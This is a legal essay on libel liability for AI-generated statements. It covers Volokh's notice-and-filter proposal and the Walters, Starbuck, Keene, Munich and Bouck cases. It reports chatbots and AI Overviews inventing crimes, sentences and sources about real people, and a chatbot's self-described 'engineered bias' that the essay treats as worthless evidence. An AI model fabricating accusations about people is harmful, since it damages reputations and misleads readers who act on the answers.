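*Large Libel Models?* (Volokh, 2023) argues that Section 230 does not protect companies from liability for most AI output, but that they are not automatically liable for it either. The plaintiff would have to prove the company's fault, as in other libel cases. A company that releases a chatbot will rarely know that the chatbot will defame a particular person, so a public figure could not prove actual malice just by showing that the company expected some errors. A private person might prove negligence by showing that the company left out a feasible safeguard, much as a customer might sue over a badly designed product.

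A complaint can alert the company that its program has made a false statement. In The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh gave the example of a man he called R.R. A chatbot had invented a federal prosecution of R.R., along with quotations that it attributed to real publications. If R.R. complains, the company's staff can search for the quotations and find that they do not exist. Volokh would then expect the company to add the accusation to a list and have software check each answer against the list before the user sees it. A company that did not do this fairly promptly would be letting its program repeat a statement that the company knew, or very probably knew, was false. If it took reasonable steps, it would not be liable for knowing falsehood, even if the filter sometimes failed.

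Volokh compared an AI company to a reporter who calls the subject of a story and hears that the accusation is false. The reporter has to look into the denial, even though this takes time. But Volokh would not require the company to investigate a genuine dispute, such as one over an accusation that a credible newspaper made and the chatbot reported accurately.

That limit matters because, under *Janklow*, a complaint alone does not prove actual malice. R.R. could give the company evidence checkable in minutes, while a senator who merely denied a bribery accusation would have given it much less.

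Volokh also thought the company should have to prove that filtering is impractical. He found it implausible that a company whose model could score near the top tenth on a bar exam could not detect a claim about a named person's embezzlement conviction. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so this argument is probably stronger now.

John Goldberg, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, largely agreed with it but thought plaintiffs would find it harder to win than Volokh supposed. Someone who loses a job because an employer asked a chatbot about him has a strong claim, but someone who only hears from a friend that a certain question produces a libel may never find out who else saw it and will struggle to prove damage. Goldberg thought it more reasonable to fear too little liability than too much, partly because the technology industry might persuade Congress to grant it immunity again.

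*The First Stab Theory*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, considers the argument that a chatbot's answer can be a valuable first step in research, even if the user has to check it afterwards. Volokh called this perhaps the strongest argument for immunity for AI providers. According to Jotwell, he rejected a legal privilege on this basis because users often do not treat the answers so cautiously.

### One false sentence, reworded

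In an invented example, a prospective client asks a chatbot about Dana Reyes, an accountant and private person who has never faced a criminal charge. The answer includes the sentence "Dana Reyes pleaded guilty in 2019 to stealing $40,000 from a church." Reyes sends the provider the sentence and the results of a court records search, and the provider blocks the sentence. A week later, another client asks whether Reyes is trustworthy, and the chatbot answers that she "left her parish job after admitting that she took donations."

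A bookseller who received the same complaint could take the book off the shelf. Customers would lose the book's accurate pages too, but the sentence could not reappear in other words. The provider has no fixed copy to remove, so taking down a statement means recognizing future sentences that make the same accusation. Henderson and colleagues noted that notice and takedown fits output that stays posted on a website better than answers that a model generates anew for each query.

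The provider could block the exact sentence, but that would not have stopped the second answer. Blocking any answer that connects Reyes with theft would have stopped it, but might also block a statement that she has no criminal record, an account of a talk she gave on protecting church funds, or accurate news about a different Dana Reyes. Blocking her name would protect her from this libel, but clients could no longer use the chatbot to check her license or experience.

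If the provider were a distributor under *Cubby*, it would not be liable for the first sentence, since it had no reason to know of it before Reyes complained. Liability for the second sentence is harder to decide. A court would probably have to ask whether the provider had reason to know of the accusation, whatever the wording, because a complaint would otherwise be nearly useless against a system that seldom repeats itself exactly. Under Volokh's proposal, the court would ask whether the filter was reasonable. He had already warned in The Volokh Conspiracy that a simple word search might not be enough because models vary their answers, so a provider that blocked only the exact sentence would have a weak defense. It would have a good one if its filter recognized paraphrases but missed this one. If the chatbot next accused Reyes of tax fraud, her complaint about the church would not have given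 the provider notice of that accusation.

### What over-blocking costs

The provider in this example has the incentive Judge Wilkinson described in *Zeran*, which is to remove too much. Volokh predicted in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that companies worried about negligence suits would limit output that names real people, and that users would lose accurate information as well as false. He also thought the expense would fall hardest on new companies. OpenAI already had more than $10 billion in funding and could afford lawyers and insurance, while a small rival might stay out of the market.

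A provider could also train its model to say only nice things about people. Henderson and colleagues pointed out that this was technically much easier than making it accurate, because software could already distinguish positive from negative text with over 97 percent accuracy on a popular test. But the model would then leave out the crimes of historical figures, or truthful information about a sexual predator. People have also invented lawsuits and court judgments to persuade internet companies to remove true statements about them, and a provider that blocks whatever people complain about would make this easier.

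### Whether the answer depends on the design

Henderson and colleagues did not think one rule could cover every kind of system. Section 230 is unlikely to protect new text generated by a model trained only to imitate text from the internet. It probably does protect a system that can only quote existing pages, as it does search snippets. Many systems retrieve documents and then write an answer from them, and for those a court would have to work out how much of the harmful statement came from the documents.

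Their most troubling example was human feedback. A company that pays people to write and rate answers can make its model safer, but the output then looks more like the company's own speech, and the company's records may show that it knew about a problem. A company that passes along a horrible text unchanged may have more protection than one that trains its model to avoid such texts, which is much the same reason not to moderate that *Stratton Oakmont* gave online services. They proposed reading Section 230(c)(2), the moderation clause, so that a good-faith effort to remove false speech would not increase a company's liability. They admitted that courts might not apply it to answers a company had shaped itself.

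For defamation, they proposed a larger change. Software has no state of mind, so courts would stop looking for one and ask whether the company had used standard practices for reducing false statements. If it had, it would not be liable. These practices might include responding to notice of a persistent error, so Reyes's complaint would still matter, but she would not have to prove what anyone at the company knew.

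Somebody would have to decide what the standard practices are and keep revising them as the systems change. Henderson and colleagues recognized that courts might have to study the technical details of every version, and suggested that a regulator could do some of this work. The proposal also conflicts with *Sullivan*'s actual malice rule for public officials, though Henderson and colleagues answered that constitutional limits on libel seem less applicable to software. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, thought the First Amendment probably protects AI output much as it protects human writing, with the same exceptions for defamation. If he is right, neither a state court nor Congress could remove the actual malice requirement for AI companies.

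## How courts have treated false statements by AI systems

*Walters v. OpenAI* appears to have been the first American libel suit over a chatbot's answer. OpenAI first tried to avoid the existing categories of libel defendant by arguing that ChatGPT is a tool and not a publisher, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host*. Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, in a one-page order with little explanation. On May 19, 2025, after the parties had gathered evidence, she granted OpenAI summary judgment for reasons that did not depend on the tool argument.

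### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts a nationally syndicated radio program about gun rights and was a media spokesman for the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. A journalist named Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving the foundation. The ABA Journal reported that he first asked ChatGPT to open a link to the lawsuit and describe it, and that ChatGPT replied that it could not open the link. After more questions, ChatGPT produced a description anyway, falsely stating that Walters was accused of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl worked out within about 90 minutes that this was wrong and never published it.

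Cason rejected the claim on three separate grounds, which Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* explains with long quotations from her order. She held that the answer was not defamatory because a reasonable reader "in Riehl's position" could not have taken it to state "actual facts". Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes invents things, he had seen OpenAI's repeated warnings, and the version he used had a cutoff date earlier than the lawsuit. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), also attributes the result to the disclaimers and to Riehl's admission that he did not believe the answer.

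This part of the ruling depends heavily on who was reading. An employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant may never have seen a chatbot invent an answer and may not know when the model's training data ends. When Walters sued, Volokh argued that a statement can be defamatory even if readers realize there is a considerable risk of error. That seems right, since people act on rumors they only half believe.

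Cason also found no evidence of fault. To prove negligence, Walters needed to show what "a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position" would have done and that OpenAI had done less. He offered no evidence on either point. He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would sometimes invent facts. Cason answered that this would amount to strict liability, because an AI company would be liable for every mistaken answer no matter how much care it took. Brennan had objected to strict liability for booksellers on similar grounds in *Smith*.

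The judge used the phrase "reasonable publisher" to describe the standard of care, not to decide whether OpenAI was a publisher or a distributor, and her reasoning did not depend on the difference. Walters had not identified a safeguard that OpenAI left out, so she did not reject Volokh's argument that leaving out a feasible safeguard could be negligent.

As a public figure, Walters would also have had to prove actual malice. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) had described him as nationally known, and Cason agreed, noting Walters's admission that the program drew 1.2 million users for each 15-minute segment. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made "industry-leading" efforts to reduce invented answers, and Walters called no witness to contradict that testimony. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular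 answer would probably be false.

Third, the claim failed on damages. Walters conceded at his deposition that the answer had caused him no actual damages. He could not recover punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, and presumed damages would have required actual malice. Without a retraction request, *Walters* also offers very little guidance on how notice affects liability. The false answer went to one reader, and OpenAI did not ignore a complaint about it.

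Goldman thought the suit was so weak that lawyers could learn only a limited amount from it, but he observed that if a disclaimer is enough to defeat a libel claim, there will be no more litigation of this kind. He was also uneasy about measuring care by industry practice, because OpenAI more or less sets that practice and smaller companies may not be able to afford to follow it. The American Enterprise Institute published a more favorable commentary, arguing that the outcome encourages companies to be open about their products' faults. The outcome does encourage openness, but writing a warning costs much less than fixing a model, and a company that could rely on the warning alone would have less reason to fix the model.

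### Starbuck v. Google

On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams (2026) of the Superior Court of Delaware refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. The plaintiff, Robby Starbuck, is a filmmaker and conservative activist who had complained to Google many times before he sued. At this stage, the judge had to accept the allegations in his complaint as true, and those described below remain unproven.

In December 2023 Starbuck discovered that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X and tagged Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A Google employee contacted him the same day. Starbuck posted again in February 2024, and two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help him without success and had submitted her resignation. By then Google had merged Bard into a newer system, Gemini.

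Google's legal department received letters from Starbuck dated July 31 and August 12, 2025. He sued over 22 later outputs, dated from August 14 to October 17. Several accused him of sexual assault, and one of the rape of a minor. Four placed him at the January 6, 2021, Capitol riot. Another reported a criminal conviction for violating a restraining order, and the last stated that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Starbuck alleged that Google's AI had invented all of this, including the sources it cited. Google did not contend that any of it was true.

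Google moved to dismiss, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged damages, publication to a third party, or actual malice. It did not invoke Section 230, and it assumed, for this motion only, that an AI output "can be defamatory". Adams therefore took no position on whether such claims are viable in general, and she did not have to decide whether Google was the outputs' speaker, publisher or distributor. Claims Journal (2026) fairly wrote that she had "punted" on the novel issues, though Google had not really raised them. A week after the ruling, Volokh took part in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion of why Section 230 offers no protection for AI-generated content. *Starbuck* is not authority for that view, since Google could still raise the statute later.

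### Who received the outputs

In Delaware, a claim survives a motion to dismiss if recovery is "reasonably conceivable", which is closer to "possible" than to the "plausible" that federal courts require. Almost every part of the opinion depends on this low standard.

Starbuck alleged that his children and colleagues had seen the false statements, and that two people, whom he did not name, had approached him about statements they had received from Google's AI. He also alleged that the AI's own output said it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to trust this output after alleging that the system regularly produced falsehoods. Adams replied that dismissing the figure would mean assuming that the system's output was never true, and a judge may not draw that kind of inference against a plaintiff before the evidence is in.

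Adams relied on the figure to infer that at least some of the 22 outputs had reached people other than Starbuck. If the figure was also invented, Starbuck will have to prove publication through actual readers, and his lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that the two strangers would have to be identified and questioned under oath. It will also matter how they came to ask. In The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), Volokh distinguished readers whom the outputs might have deceived from people who, like Riehl, already knew about the false statements and were only investigating them.

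Google also argued that Tennessee law governed and does not presume damages. Adams rejected the damages argument, finding that emotional distress is enough under Tennessee law. Starbuck had described his fear that someone would attack him or his family over crimes he did not commit.

### Why notice could support actual malice

A company has no single mind, so a public figure suing one must show that the particular people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. At a newspaper, those people are usually the reporter and editor. No one at Google wrote or approved the sentence about the shooting, and without some warning it is hard to see how anyone there could have known it was false.

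The letters could fill that gap. Adams described a possible sequence in which the letters identified the accusations Starbuck later sued over and reached the people who police the AI's outputs, who then knew about the falsehoods and did nothing. Earlier libel rulings had allowed courts to infer actual malice from a refusal to retract, or from evidence that a defendant suspected an error and would not acknowledge it. When Starbuck sued, the Volokh Conspiracy post had similarly said that continued publication after Google's executives and lawyers knew of the false statements might be enough.

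Google argued that Starbuck had not said what was in the letters, but Adams noted that Google had not produced them either. Google also objected that the letters went to lawyers instead of engineers. Adams would not assume that the legal department had no part in policing outputs, since managing such a system is "certainly a team effort". Starbuck also did not have to explain at this stage how Google could have fixed the problem, so the practicality of a filter, which is central to Volokh's proposal, is left for later in the case.

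How far this theory extends will probably depend on what the letters said. Both letters predate all 22 outputs, so they can only have described earlier versions of the same accusations. A letter about the Capitol riot would be good evidence that Google knew the claim was false in the four outputs that repeated it. It would be weak evidence that anyone at Google knew the October story about a shooting was false, unless repeated warnings about invented crimes are enough to make ignoring the next one reckless. Adams did not have to address this question, but she declined to disregard the older posts on X, even though they concerned Bard and different falsehoods, partly because Google had combined Bard with Gemini.

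Starbuck needs the letters to show more than a complaint to a bookstore would have to. He has to show that the people at Google responsible for the statements knew, or strongly suspected, that they were false, not just that Google knew the statements were there. He will eventually need clear and convincing evidence of that knowledge or suspicion.

Another of the plaintiff's arguments for actual malice attracted more attention. He alleged that Google's AI had told him it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not rule out, before any evidence, that the system could examine its own design and report on it accurately. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) singles out this theory as the notable feature of the case. Volokh had already dismissed the chatbot's supposed admissions as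 "red herrings" because an AI's statements about the facts are not evidence of what the facts are. Volokh is right, because the system produced the confession in the same way as it produced the fictitious ex-wife who appears in two of the outputs. The letters are much stronger evidence of actual malice, and the case would be better without the confession.

### Why Walters did not help Google

Google relied on *Walters* to argue that its disclaimers prevented any reasonable reader from believing the outputs and negated malice. Adams distinguished the case mainly because Cason had ruled after discovery, with evidence of which warnings Riehl saw and how he interpreted them. Starbuck's complaint did not mention a disclaimer, Google had not attached one, and Adams could not tell whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen any warning.

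The cases also differed in substance. Delaware does not require proof that the reader believed the statement, so Riehl's disbelief, which mattered in Georgia, would not by itself defeat a claim in Delaware. Walters argued only that OpenAI knew its model made mistakes, while Starbuck alleged that he had told Google about the problem before the outputs appeared. The two rulings are therefore consistent. Google may still win on its disclaimers, but it will have to show who saw them.

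### Keene v. Google

James Keene, whose work as an FBI operative inspired the television series *Black Bird*, sued Google over AI Overviews, the summaries it generates above its search results. *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny, reports that in May 2025 an overview described him, "according to Wikipedia", as serving life in prison with no chance of parole. Keene says in his complaint that Wikipedia reported no such sentence. A later overview included the claim that he had murdered three women.

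Google argued in a January 2026 brief that ordinary users would not believe that its overviews conveyed facts, given their disclaimers, as Mealey's' *Google* (2026) reported. It also called the overviews starting points for research, which is close to the "first step" argument that Volokh had considered and rejected. In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal trial court for the Northern District of Illinois let part of the case go forward. Bot Mutiny reports that he treated Keene as a limited public figure, who must prove actual malice, and found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. Like Adams, he did not let the disclaimer end the case at the pleading stage, and he applied the stricter federal standard.

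Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14 that relies heavily on notice. He says that he complained twice in late May 2025 and again after June 27, and that Google apologized privately for what it called an unknown error by its AI. He alleges that on June 15, 2026, an overview again described him as serving life without parole, this time in Butner, North Carolina. If he can prove the complaints and the repetition, this is clearer evidence than anything in *Starbuck*, because the repeated accusation is recognizably the one he had reported a year earlier.

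Other statements in the amended complaint are harder to connect to those complaints. Overviews from July and September 2026 allegedly called Keene a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a former "kingpin", and said he was sentenced to ten years in 1996 for a conspiracy involving marijuana and weapons. Keene did go to prison before he worked for the FBI, but he denies ever selling guns, facing a weapons charge or being a kingpin. Google would not obviously learn from a complaint about an invented life sentence that its summaries also exaggerate his real record. Google had not answered the amended complaint by October 15.

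The words "according to Wikipedia" also matter to the distributor comparison because they present the accusation as someone else's publication, like the books a bookstore sells. If Keene is right about the article, there was no such publication for Google to pass on.

Durkin's case is one of a growing number. By July 2026 Volokh had counted nine American libel suits over AI output. In one, a federal court sent a business's claim against Google back to the Minnesota state courts because Google had missed a deadline. The two most recent suits he counted allege that the AI mischaracterized something real rather than simply inventing it, so a court will have to compare the output closely with its sources.

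### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A German court has already made that comparison. Two related publishing companies sued Google in the Munich Regional Court over an AI Overview that linked them to dubious business practices, such as subscription traps. Google's system had confused them with another company. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), the warning notice behind the summary concerned that other company, not the publishers.

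Google relied on European rules that protect search engines when they list third-party content. Under these rules, a platform that acts as a passive conduit is liable only if someone notifies it of an obvious legal violation and it fails to act. This is fairly close to the knowledge standard in *Cubby*. Google also argued that it had not adopted the third-party content in the overview as its own.

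The court held that the overview consisted of "independent, new, and substantive statements" and was therefore Google's own content. A list of search results points readers to what others have written, but this overview contained claims that did not appear in the search results. The court also reasoned that only Google could correct the system that produced them. With an ordinary search result, the publishers could have sued whoever wrote the page, but here there was no such person. Volokh raised the same practical difficulty in arguing against immunity in the United States.

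Because the Munich court treated the statements as Google's own, Google lost the protection for passive conduits and could not rely on the rule that it need act only after notice of an obvious violation. The publishers had sent a cease-and-desist letter, and Google did not at first correct the overview. Such a letter is the plaintiff's main evidence of fault in the American cases, but it was not the Munich court's reason for attributing the statements to Google.

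Security Management reported that the court granted a temporary injunction ordering Google to stop spreading the false claims and held that the overview had no free-speech protection because an algorithm had produced it. An American court would probably have difficulty reaching the same free-speech holding if Volokh is right that the First Amendment covers AI output much as it covers human writing. Google said it would appeal and stressed that the decision (No. 26 O 869/26) was not yet final. Even if the decision stands, its reasoning applies better to summaries that add false claims to their sources than to summaries that accurately repeat a false source.

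### Bouck v. Meta and Section 230

*Bouck v. Meta*, decided in March 2026, is the American ruling closest to the Munich court's question, though it concerned advertisements rather than a chatbot. A federal trial court in California considered whether Section 230 protected Meta from claims over advertisements made with the help of its AI tools. According to the law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), the court accepted that a platform's AI tools can make it a "creator" of an advertisement. The platform would then be an information content provider under the statute and would lose its immunity for that content.

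The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, and its decision does not bind other courts, but it is still a problem for AI providers. With an advertisement, an outside advertiser decides what to sell and usually what to claim. If a platform can share responsibility for creating an advertisement that a customer commissioned, a company whose chatbot produces a false accusation of embezzlement unprompted has an even weaker claim that the information came from someone else.

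Under the test that courts applied to Roommates.com and Yelp, a platform's protection would depend largely on what its tool contributed to the advertisement. The platform would probably lose its protection if the tool wrote the false promise in the advertisement, but probably not if the tool only brightened the advertiser's photograph, even if the advertisement was fraudulent.
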